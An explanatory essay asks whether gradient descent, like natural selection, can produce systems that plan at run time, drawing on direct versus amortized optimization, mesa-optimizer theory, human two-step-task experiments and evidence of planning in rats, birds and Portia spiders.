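# Natural selection and human planning as a precedent for trained AI systems that plan at run time

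## Natural selection, gradient descent and planning at run time: the terms and the argument

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Nothing in the process represents what a trait will be good for later. Yet it produced humans, who can imagine next winter, compare several ways of getting through it and pick one. AI safety researchers disagree about what this implies for neural networks, which training also adjusts according to their results, without looking ahead.

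An *outer optimizer* is a process that shapes a system by selecting or adjusting it based on its results. The outer optimizer is natural selection for organisms and *gradient descent* for neural networks. Gradient descent is a training method that repeatedly changes a network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) by small steps in the direction that lowers its measured error. A system's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions, however the system computes it. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. *Run time* is the period in which a finished system acts or answers, after the outer optimizer has shaped it. The boundary between the two periods is sharp for a network whose parameters stay fixed after training, but less sharp for an animal that keeps learning all its life.

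A trained network might plan at run time, as a person does. Or all the searching and comparing might have happened during training, giving the network a large stock of good responses to apply.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The usual terms for these two possibilities come from *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) by Beren Millidge, who borrowed them from Bayesian statistics. *Direct optimization* means computing a response to the present situation by comparing candidate actions against an objective. *Amortized optimization* means optimizing in advance, so that a learned mapping gives a good response without a new search.

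Chess shows the difference. A searching program has the rules and a way to score positions. It lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on until its time runs out. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and plays the move that leads to the best result it can force. It builds this tree for a single move and then discards it. To build an amortized player, designers collect a very large number of positions, each paired with a good move, and use gradient descent to adjust a network's parameters until its answers match. The trained network then produces a move in one *forward pass*, a single run of the computation through its layers. Millidge points out that the searching program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, while the amortized player would need to train on millions of games.

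Millidge wrote out the mathematics for a problem in statistical inference. A reader of the version he later posted on the forum LessWrong, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, proposed a plainer pair of formulas that also covers the choice of actions. Let g be the whole system, x the situation and y a possible response. A direct optimizer computes

g(x) = argmin over y in A of L(y)

Here A is the set of responses the system can examine, L(y) measures how bad a response is, and "argmin" picks out the response for which that number is smallest. L depends tacitly on x, since a good move in one position is a blunder in another. An amortized optimizer computes

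g(x) = f_φ(x), where φ = argmin over φ of the average of L(y, f_φ(x)) over the pairs (x, y) in D

Here f_φ is a network with parameters φ, D is a dataset of situations paired with good responses, and L now measures how far the network's response is from the recorded one. The direct optimizer minimizes over responses separately in each situation, while the amortized optimizer minimizes over parameters once, during training, and only evaluates f_φ at run time.

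Training does not require a dataset of good responses. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a variant that scores the model's own answers on the objective, so nobody has to supply correct ones. This variant is closer to natural selection, which depends on how well organisms survive and reproduce and uses no solved examples. Amortization can also save time. For one network in the tutorial that encodes images of handwritten digits, solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the trained network reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

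But an amortized system does only as well in a new situation as its learned mapping allows, whereas a direct optimizer can work out a response unlike any it has produced before. Most systems that search therefore combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned network suggests promising moves and estimates how good positions are, and a search uses these suggestions and estimates to avoid exploring hopeless branches. Millidge thinks humans also combine the two, acting mostly from habit but planning when a task is new and matters to them. DragonGod, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, summarizes Millidge's post in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023) and, because systems can mix direct and amortized optimization, prefers to treat them as two ends of a spectrum.

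### The argument that training does the work

In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023), DragonGod then built an argument on this distinction. "Consequentialism" here means choosing actions by their expected consequences, not the ethical theory. DragonGod had argued earlier that no physical system could choose all its real-world actions by calculating their effects on one fixed goal, because the calculation is too large. Yet natural selection appears to optimize everything organisms do for reproductive success. This raises the question of what an outer optimizer can do that the organism cannot.

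Part of the answer is computing power. Developers use far more of it to train a model than to run it once, often by orders of magnitude, and they have commercial reasons to keep each use cheap. Some train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense, because a small model costs less to run. Natural selection draws on the lives of a whole population over many generations. The time available also differs. A robot or a self-driving car must act within a fraction of a second, while a training run lasts months and natural selection has run for hundreds or thousands of generations.

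DragonGod's remaining point is that a planner faces a harder problem than an outer optimizer, because it has to predict the results of its possible actions. In chaotic systems, no amount of computing power allows prediction very far ahead. An outer optimizer makes no predictions. It lets the system act and then selects or adjusts based on what happened. DragonGod gives the example of a child stubbing a toe. To avoid this by planning for reproductive success, the child would have to estimate how an injured toe might affect its chances of having offspring decades later. Pain evolved instead, because ancestors who avoided such injuries left more descendants, without anyone having to work out why. The outer optimizer also has far more data to use. A language model's training covered trillions of words or word fragments, while a model of early 2023 could take in only a few thousand at run time.

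DragonGod concludes that a lot of the work of consequentialism happens in the outer process, not in the system it produces, and adds that it "can't really be any other way". DragonGod had earlier written "most of the work", which readers quote in their replies.

The post also distinguishes total from partial optimization. In *total* optimization, a system bases every action on its expected effect on fixed final goals, so it eats, sleeps and plays only because doing so serves those goals best. In *partial* or task-specific optimization, a system uses search or planning as one tool among several, for particular jobs such as choosing a chess move or arranging a trip. DragonGod denies that capable systems in the real world will be total optimizers, but readily allows that they may optimize for specific tasks.

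The parts of the argument are not equally strong. The points about computing power and time depend on what developers choose to pay for and what users will tolerate, and DragonGod concedes that people may wait longer for a sufficiently better answer. The point about real consequences depends on neither, but it is limited because an outer optimizer can use only the consequences of situations that have occurred. After a discussion with DragonGod, one reader accepted that powerful systems would use heuristics for most decisions, but held that explicit thought works best in novel situations and is also needed to revise the heuristics.

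Another exchange under the post was about how to measure "work". DragonGod had in mind bits of selection, each of which halves the set of candidates. A critic tried to count the bits per generation in human evolution, allowing 1 for child mortality of about half, 26.5 for one sperm out of a hundred million, and 10 for very unequal numbers of offspring among men. He doubled the sum to 75 bits to be generous, and remarked that a programmer writing a thousand lines of code exceeds this many times over in a day. The reply was that a bit of natural selection is worth more, because it tests the success of a whole organism in a complex environment, and no programmer can do 75 bits of selection in a day on which designs for a mind produce intelligence. That seems right, but then counting bits cannot show where most of the work gets done. DragonGod granted that the claim fits humans only if one counts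 cultural as well as biological selection.

### The reply from precedent

Natural selection produced humans who plan. This counts against expecting trained systems only to replay what training found, since the same reasoning would have predicted no human planning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the comparison its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a learned system a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for outputs that score high on an objective it represents. The prefix comes from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta". In their account, most organisms are not mesa-optimizers. Plants, for example, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand, without trying to achieve anything. Human behaviour, they say, comes partly from goal-directed optimization in the brain, which is why humans can do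 things that are entirely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers.

Scott Alexander gives a more everyday example in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

Set out as premises, the reply runs:

1. Natural selection is an outer optimizer. It selects organisms on their results and has no foresight.
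2. Natural selection produced humans, who at run time predict the consequences of several options and choose by those predictions.
3. So an outer optimizer without foresight can produce a planner.
4. Gradient descent is an outer optimizer without foresight, and resembles natural selection in whatever respects made planners a possible product.
5. So gradient descent can produce a planner.

The biology is hard to dispute. Extending the argument to machines relies on the claimed resemblance between gradient descent and natural selection, which the human case cannot establish by itself. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that the situation with evolution is more complicated than they have presented it, that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and that they offer it only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Their more careful arguments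 concern the conditions of training and do not depend on the human example.

The reply is also a weaker objection to DragonGod's post than it first appears. Humans plan trips and meals but do not derive every act from a final goal, so they are task-specific optimizers, which the post allows for. The human precedent counts against a stronger view, that the outer optimizer does so much that it leaves nothing worth calling planning for run time.

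### Possible, likely, or expected by default

Writers who appeal to the precedent draw different conclusions from it. The weakest is that runtime planners are *possible* products of gradient descent. One could also conclude that they are *likely*, meaning that training of some specified kind produces them more often than not. The strongest conclusion is that they are to be *expected by default*, meaning that ordinary training for capable behaviour will sooner or later produce them whether or not anyone intends it, so their absence would need explaining.

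A single case is enough to show that the same outcome is possible in neural networks, provided nothing about them prevents it. In 2022 Millidge thought their structure largely did. Search needs repetition and branching, but the networks of the day computed each output in a forward pass of fixed length with no loops, so he expected powerful search inside the network to be quite difficult. One reader objected that nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer requires. In the LessWrong version, Millidge added that an optimizer might form across many passes even if none fits inside one, because a language model feeds each piece of text it writes back in as input.

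A claim about how likely planning is to arise requires a rate, which cannot be estimated from one species. Anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that plans, so we would observe the human case however rarely natural selection produces planning. Estimating the rate would require evidence from other lineages and from experiments with artificial outer optimizers, along with an account of the conditions that favour planning. Hubinger and colleagues described those conditions in 2019 as very poorly understood.

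Alexander argues for the strongest conclusion. He benefits from considering his actions and choosing the one that best achieves his goal, and presumably his reader does too. Planning therefore seems to help in a broad class of situations, it would be surprising if planning agents were not an effective design for AI, and "we should expect gradient descent to stumble across them eventually". But gradient descent may not find a design just because it is effective. The design may be out of reach for a method that moves by small steps, each of which must improve performance, or it may lose to one that needs fewer resources and does the same job well enough. Alexander himself says earlier in the essay that optimizers don't necessarily work better than systems that execute instincts. If so, whether gradient descent will find planning agents is an open question that depends on the task and the training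 method, rather than something to expect by default.

### What counts as a runtime planner

A *runtime planner* is a system that, when it acts, predicts the consequences of several options and chooses among them by those predictions. A weather model is not a runtime planner, because it predicts without choosing. Some game-playing programs store a number for each action in each situation, learned from past reward, and take the action with the highest number. They are not runtime planners either, because they compare options without predicting their consequences. DragonGod counts such programs as optimizing their own stored values, while Millidge classes them as amortized optimization, which suggests that the middle of the spectrum is blurred. A runtime planner need not predict well, search for long or plan all the time.

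It also doesn't specify where the planning came from. A chess program with a hand-written search is a runtime planner, but it is no evidence about what gradient descent produces. AlphaGo is harder to classify because it learned to judge positions through gradient descent, but its engineers wrote the search. The comparison with natural selection requires the planning itself to be learned.

A system can get good results without planning. Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search, because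 its designer did the searching. An image classifier is likewise produced by optimization but generally does not optimize anything itself.

The difficulty is greater with networks than with bottle caps, because a well-trained amortized system can give the same answers as a search, as in Amos's example of the digit images. One reader of Millidge's post argued that language models imitate goal-seeking humans so well that they must do something close to search inside the forward pass. Another replied that, given the scale of training, the models might have learned heuristics that together produce goal-directed behaviour without search. Transcripts of ordinary conversations would not be enough to tell which reader was right.

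Changing the situation gives a better test than watching more of the same behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat fails the test. Together with its designers it would pass, since designers who knew of the change would have built it differently. For most policies trained by reward, Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy generally does not, because it would behave differently only after retraining.

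A frozen network that plans could be an exception. If its inputs reflect the change, its predictions shift, and so does its choice, without retraining. But passing this test would not be conclusive evidence of planning, because training that included many such changes might have taught the network a response to each. To distinguish planning from learned responses, researchers have to look for the predictions inside the network and check that altering them changes the choice.

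## Humans: how much they plan, and what natural selection supplied

The argument from precedent assumes that humans are runtime planners. A person's memory of weighing up a decision does not establish that the weighing produced the choice, or how often people choose that way. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied both questions in experiments. They call a choice *model-based* if the person makes it by simulating consequences in a model of the world, and *model-free* if it rests on values or habits stored from past reward. This distinction is close to the one between direct and amortized optimization.

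Most behaviour could come from planning or from repeating what worked before. A commuter who takes the usual train may have compared the routes that morning, or may be acting from habit. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the value of an outcome, an older method that is common in work with animals. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenters pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and then let the animal press again without giving it any pellets. If the animal predicts which pellet each lever brings, it will avoid the lever for the flavour that was paired with illness. If it relies on how well pressing has worked in the past, it will treat the levers alike, since pressing has never led to anything bad.

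### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, turned this one-off change into a game in which the values keep changing. On each trial, the player first chooses between two options, A and B. The choice leads to one of two second-stage states, X and Y. Option A leads to X on 70% of trials (a *common* transition) and to Y on the other 30% (a *rare* transition). For B, the percentages are reversed. In either state, the player chooses between two further options, each with its own chance of paying out money. The 70/30 split never changes, but the chances of a payout drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

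The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose a player chooses A, lands in Y against the odds, and wins. In its simplest form, a model-free chooser updates the stored value of its first choice by

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α [r − Q(A)]

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for no win, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Q(A) rises after any win, whichever state the player passed through, so the chooser becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based chooser works out the values from its knowledge of the transitions:

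Q(A) = 0.7 V(X) + 0.3 V(Y)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(X) + 0.7 V(Y)

V is the value of the best option available in a state. If the win raises V(Y) by 0.1, Q(A) rises by 0.03 and Q(B) by 0.07. The chooser now leans towards B, the option it did not take, because B is the better way back to Y. The same reasoning gives a prediction for every kind of trial:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free chooser tends to | Model-based chooser tends to |
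|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat its first choice | repeat its first choice |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat its first choice | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat its first choice |

Seventeen people played 201 trials each. As a group, they were more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a purely model-free chooser would ignore. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people, and the dependence on the transition was clear in 10. Seven people showed both.

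To measure the mixture, Daw and colleagues fitted a combined model to each person's choices:

Q = w Q_MB + (1 − w) Q_MF

Q_MB and Q_MF are an option's values under the model-based and model-free methods, and w is the weight on planning. The median weights were 39% for model-based values and 61% for model-free values. These weights measure how strongly each set of values influenced choices in one game, not how often people plan.

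### Whether the task measures planning

A subject might show the model-based pattern without planning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated two ways this could happen. The first, "reward-as-cue", is a fixed rule that bases the next choice on the last trial: after a win in X choose A, after a win in Y choose B, and after a failure make the opposite choice. The second, "latent-state", keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and has a stored choice for each state. Neither strategy involves predicting where a choice will lead, but after a rare transition and a win, both favour the option a planner would.

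The original game also gives players little reason to plan. Akam and colleagues found in simulations that a model-based agent with the best possible settings won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also found by simulation that planning does not improve results in this design. Akam and colleagues then simulated a version with more predictable transitions and a larger gap between good and bad states. The model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4%, but the latent-state strategy did about as well as planning. Redesigning the game also carries a risk, since Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that fairly small changes can make a purely model-free agent produce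 the pattern that researchers normally take as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues doubt that such strategies explain most of the human results. A player could discover the fixed rule only after the better state had changed many times, and people usually play about 200 trials. The experimenters also explain the transitions beforehand, which encourages people to plan from the start. Such strategies are a greater concern in animals, which train much longer, and in people after extended practice.

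One remedy is to reverse the transitions now and then, so that A starts leading mostly to Y. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes such a task. After a reversal, a fixed rule that bases the next choice on where the last reward was stops working, while a planner only has to update its model. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) tried reversals with 42 volunteers in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*. The game was too complex for most of them, although a few learned its structure. Few people therefore plan in the version that best excludes imitations of planning.

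The opposite error is also possible, because a planner who misunderstands the game can look partly habitual. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that this has happened often. They recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they set out to study habits but got results that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the game. When they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story about physical causes and effects, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared. On this view, some of the 61% in the original experiment may reflect confusion rather than habit.

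Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues told players almost nothing about the game. Players saw circles light up on a screen, pressed arrow keys, and had to discover how the first choice affected what followed. In the version with fixed transitions, 67 healthy volunteers played sessions of 300 trials. In the first session, their choices followed reward and showed no detectable effect of the transition. By the third, only 10 of the 67 were using model-based control. The researchers also fitted three models of planners with false beliefs about the game. All three fit the choices worse than the ordinary models did, so those false beliefs do not explain why the players seemed to choose by habit.

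The experiments are easier to reconcile if the amount of planning depends heavily on what people know. People plan a good deal when they understand the game, but mostly repeat choices that were rewarded when they must work it out from wins and losses. If so, no single percentage describes how much humans plan. *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) warns more generally that sorting all learning into two systems can distort the questions researchers ask. But the evidence supports the claim that people sometimes choose by using a model of where their actions lead.

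### When people plan, and how far ahead

People plan less when their attention is elsewhere, because planning takes mental resources, which are limited. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) found that people relied more on model-free learning when they made choices while doing a demanding second task.

People also weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool and colleagues found that people planned more in a game where planning gave more accurate choices than habit, especially when accuracy earned larger rewards. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), the same group found that people relied more on habit when planning became more complicated.

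Experience can teach people when to plan. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested 140 people in *When models matter*, and those who had trained in a setting where planning was useful planned more in a later test. Millidge notes that designers of hybrid programs usually fix in advance what the learned network does and what the search does, while a person can shift between learned responses and search as circumstances change.

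How far ahead people look is harder to measure, and the two-step task has only one transition to think through. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) used a three-step game in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*. They found that people simulate some of the steps and then use a stored value to judge the position they have reached, a strategy they call "plan-until-habit". With a planning depth of one step, for example, a player would imagine the result of each first move and then rely on a general impression of how good it is. AlphaGo's search similarly ends its branches with a learned estimate instead of further moves.

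When Keramati and colleagues increased the time pressure, people planned less deeply. Deeper search is more accurate but slower, so the depth reflects a balance between speed and accuracy. The experiment shows that depth varies within the same person and that habit takes over where mental simulation stops. The game had only three steps, so it can't show the greatest depth people are capable of, and a skilled player of chess or Go may look further.

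People who solve problems outside the laboratory also seem to examine few complete possibilities. In the comments under the LessWrong essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), the essayist estimated that a person evaluates perhaps a few dozen options directly, while search algorithms typically evaluate millions. A critic agreed that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, but considered these ways to search efficiently. The essayist preferred to call such reasoning "not very search-like". The numbers are impressions, but evaluating a few dozen options is more than enough to count as planning at run time.

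### How plans become habits

Repeating an action changes how a person or animal produces it. In devaluation experiments, an animal that has only recently learned to press a lever for food avoids the lever once the food has lost its value. After extensive training under suitable conditions, it presses anyway. The usual interpretation is that control of the action has shifted from planning to habit.

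Practice also makes human choices less demanding, although choices in the two-step task may still look planned. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) had people do this task for three days. On some trials, they also did a number task, in which they had to remember which of two numbers was larger in value and which appeared in larger type. The number task lowered the weight on planning by 0.12 among beginners. It made no detectable difference among people who had practised the two-step task by itself for two days before the number task was added on the third. A separate group practised both tasks together, and their weight on planning during trials with the number task rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

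Economides and colleagues describe this as model-based reasoning becoming automatic, and suggest several explanations. The brain may carry out the same calculation more efficiently or in a different region. Recognizing the images and remembering recent results may take less effort, which frees resources for planning. Or the player may do the calculation at the end of each trial, when the reward appears, and store the result for next time. In that case the player still uses a model, but no longer when choosing.

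Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may instead replace planning with a latent-state strategy. In their example of travel from home to work, a newcomer to a city has to think about many possible journeys. An experienced commuter may need to ask only whether it is rush hour, and then take whichever route has worked best under that condition. The commuter adapts to circumstances without comparing routes that day. This strategy is hard to distinguish from fast planning using the weights that Economides and colleagues measured, because both produce nearly the same pattern of choices.

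A person can also store part of a calculation. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) studied the *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which states tend to follow from each state. When a reward changes, these predictions are still correct, so a person can use them to work out new values quickly. When the sequence of states changes, the predictions are wrong until the person relearns them. A person who planned afresh would cope with both kinds of change, while one who relied on a simple habit would cope with neither. In two behavioural studies, people adapted better to changes in reward than to changes in sequence, as expected if they used stored predictions.

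All this is amortized optimization within a single life. A person solves a problem by thinking, solves it again, and eventually has the answer ready. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, point to evidence that planning and habit are more intertwined than they would be if they simply competed for control. If plans become habits, a practised person may now plan very little while doing something that took a lot of planning to learn. An observer could attribute the commuter's route to past rewards when it began as a deliberate comparison of streets and trains.

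It makes sense for a brain to keep both methods. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioural control* describes a trade-off between simple computation and flexible, efficient use of experience.

### What selection built

The fact that humans plan is consistent with several accounts of what natural selection supplied. Selection may have produced a planner, with inherited brain circuits for simulating and comparing outcomes, that needs experience only to learn facts about the world. It may have produced a more general learner that comes to plan because planning is useful in the world it grows up in. Or it may have produced a learner that acquires planning from other people through language, teaching and imitation.

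The precedent's meaning depends on which of these possibilities is true. If selection built the planning circuits, an outer optimizer produced a planner directly. If selection built a learner, it made a second process possible, lifetime learning, and that process produced the planning. Whether AI training corresponds to evolution or to lifetime learning is a separate question.

Watching children grow up does not easily show whether the ability to plan is inherited or learned. Newborns do not plan days ahead, but older children may. In the years between, the child's brain matures, the child acts and sees what happens, and adults explain things. Planning would improve with age if the child inherited circuits that matured slowly, but also if the child learned to plan alone or from others. Inherited traits can also appear after birth, as adult teeth do.

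Language complicates the comparison further because it can give a child a model of something the child has never encountered, such as what happens to a plant that nobody waters. It might also teach the child how to plan, as when an adult asks what the child will need tomorrow and what will happen if it rains. Researchers have made a story version of the two-step task for children, and its success inspired Hare and Feher da Silva's new instructions for adults. The story gives listeners a model of the task but doesn't show where they got the ability to use that model to make choices.

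An explanation from another person can lead adults to plan when experience alone has not. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues had volunteers learn an unfamiliar game, and after three sessions and 900 trials most were still not planning. The researchers then explained the game's structure to 41 of the volunteers who were not planning, and 21 of them used model-based control in the next session. Only 1 of 16 similar volunteers who received no explanation did so.

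The 21 adults could probably already plan before they were given the explanation, but either lacked a model to plan with or had not realized that the model mattered. Their reaction times support the second possibility. Even in the first session, they responded faster after common transitions than after rare ones, taking about 399 milliseconds compared with 514. At some level they had learned what usually followed each first choice and were preparing to respond to it, though their choices did not yet reflect that knowledge.

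So a person can predict an outcome without using the prediction to choose. Planning requires a model of the world, a way of comparing the outcomes the model predicts, and a tendency to make that comparison. These can have different origins. The players of this game got much of their model from instruction, and people in the study by Held and colleagues used experience to learn when planning was worthwhile. The method of comparison could still depend on circuits that evolved by natural selection.

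The experiment can't show how much natural selection contributes, because every volunteer was an adult who had spent years talking, going to school and arranging a life with other people. Half of those who received the explanation still showed no detectable planning in the next session, so instruction isn't sufficient. At most, the results show that adults can apply an existing ability to a new model very quickly, and that they often get the model from other people.

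### Culture and individual search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives culture a larger role. When a reader objected that search is central to human capabilities, the essayist replied that search is not what sets humans apart from other species. On this view, called the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale across space and time. Individual humans need not be especially good at thinking, optimizing or searching.

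Copying can replace much planning. Someone who follows a recipe benefits from earlier cooks' experiments without repeating them or knowing why each step is there. If useful practices spread because the people who follow them do better, culture works like an outer optimizer. Much behaviour that looks planned could have developed this way.

The reader replied that culture and search both matter, and argued that a collection of heuristics can't produce printing presses or steam engines unless long evolutionary trial and error has supplied the heuristics first. But people build steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers, so something faster than natural selection must find the design.

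This rules out genetic evolution as the source of the steam engine, but not cultural trial and error, which does not need generations of breeding. Many people could each make a small change to an existing machine, keep it if the machine worked better, and pass the result on, with nobody planning the whole design. But inventors probably do not make their changes blindly. Someone who fits a valve to a boiler usually expects it to do something, and chooses it over other parts for that reason. Even a small change can involve a prediction and a choice. When it does, planning and cultural accumulation work together, because people plan small improvements and others copy the ones that succeed.

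Copying may also require thought. A learner who imitates everyone will pick up bad practices along with good ones, so some researchers have proposed that cumulative culture depends on explicit reasoning about whom or what to copy. *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* (2021) tested this by having people make such choices during a demanding second task. The second task interfered with their choices, but it also interfered with very simple decisions, including some that needed no flexible strategy. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that good copying depends specially on deliberate thought.

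The essayist and the reader were partly answering different questions. The essayist wanted to explain why humans have done so much better than other species. The reader claimed only that search is useful to humans, and plausibly to other species. The argument from precedent depends only on the reader's claim, and the importance of culture does not count against that claim. Culture bears more on how likely selection is to produce planning. If most of the human advantage came from imitation and language, then human success is weak evidence that selection strongly favours planning for its own sake.

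The premise that natural selection produced human planners therefore needs qualifying. Humans plan only for some tasks and some of the time, usually to a limited depth. Their ability to plan is partly inherited and partly learned, and the knowledge they plan with often comes from other people.

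## Other species: how often natural selection has produced planners

Natural selection has shaped millions of species besides humans, and many of them survive without planning. A swimming bacterium changes direction more often when the food around it gets scarcer, which tends to carry it towards richer water. A seedling bends towards a window because the cells on its shaded side grow longer. Both respond in inherited ways, without predicting what will happen next.

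Animals with brains are harder to classify, as the digger wasp *Sphex* shows. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, and comes out to pull it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, one wasp repeated this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

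In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the results were mixed from the start. Fabre repeated the test forty times on one wasp, but in another colony the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few trials. Jane Brockmann reported the most careful version in 1985. She moved the prey to 15 different positions for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful, because prey can jam in the tunnel if it is badly positioned when the wasp pulls it in, and wasps of some species go inside to turn around.

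These corrections make the wasp less rigid without making her a planner. A wasp that drops a step after several failures may simply have learned from them. Walter Teschner watched one wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough. On the seventh attempt, she held it by the middle and braked it with her legs while she turned. She may have foreseen that this would work, or just varied her movements until one succeeded.

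### Rats at a junction

Recordings from the brains of rats give more direct evidence of look-ahead. A rat at a junction in a maze often stops and turns its head to look down each path, which psychologists call *vicarious trial and error*. As *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* recounts, Edward Tolman found that rats did this more while they were learning to tell two curtains apart than after they had learned.

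Johnson and Redish recorded from *place cells* in the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. A place cell normally fires when the rat is in one particular spot, so researchers can tell where the rat is from which cells are active. The rats ran a maze made of several T-junctions. When a rat paused and looked around at the junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences, cells for places further ahead fired in sequence, first along one possible route and then along another.

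The leading non-planning explanation of such activity is that it reflects a route the rat has already settled on, perhaps out of habit. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* shows that place cells can behave this way. In 25 groups of about 11 cells each, taken from six rats, activity at the start of the maze predicted the route the rat was about to run better than chance, and the patterns differed between two routes to the same goal. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that activity in the five seconds before a rat entered an arena predicted where it would go and by what path. Neither result requires the rat to compare alternatives.

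The sequences that Johnson and Redish recorded are better evidence because they covered routes the rat did not take as well as the one it did, and a rat that had already chosen would have little use for the other routes. The timing of the pauses is also consistent with planning. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, rodents pause in this way when a choice is hard or the rewards have changed, and stop once a simple rule such as "turn left here" is enough. But planning also requires the predictions to guide the choice, and *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* points out that researchers know little about how a rat's expectations become linked to particular actions.

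### Birds, apes and a small spider

Experiments on birds and apes usually test whether an animal prepares for a need it does not yet have. Hiding food does not show this by itself, since a young squirrel buries nuts before it has lived through a winter. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues therefore had western scrub-jays, members of the crow family, wake on some mornings in a compartment with breakfast and on others in one without. When the birds unexpectedly got food one evening, they stored more of it in the compartment without breakfast. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool away with them and brought it back hours later, when they could use it to get a reward. Other researchers have found that ravens save tools too.

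Both kinds of result can be explained without foresight. A jay may tend to store food wherever food has been scarce. An ape or raven that has often used a tool to get food may come to value the tool itself, and keep it without anticipating a future use for it.

Some surprising evidence of planning comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. They have excellent eyesight and brains that would fit on a pinhead. Even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons by current estimates, compared with about 85 billion in a human. *Portia* often takes a detour to reach its prey. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes an early experiment in which a spider on a pedestal could see its prey but could reach it only by climbing a particular bent rod. The spider climbed down and went to that rod, even when this first took it away from the prey, and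 kept going after the prey was out of sight.

*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the test. From the top of a tower, each spider could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each display. The apparatus stood in water, which *Portia* avoids, so the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from the lures and find the start of the correct walkway. Once the spider left the tower, the experimenters emptied both displays, so it could not steer by sight of the prey. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one. Each spider took the test once and had never seen the apparatus before, which rules out trial and error.

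Cross and colleagues conclude that the spider forms a plan on the tower and then carries it out. The spider does seem to remember what it saw. When the researchers hid a lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds and replaced it with a different species of prey, fewer spiders attacked.

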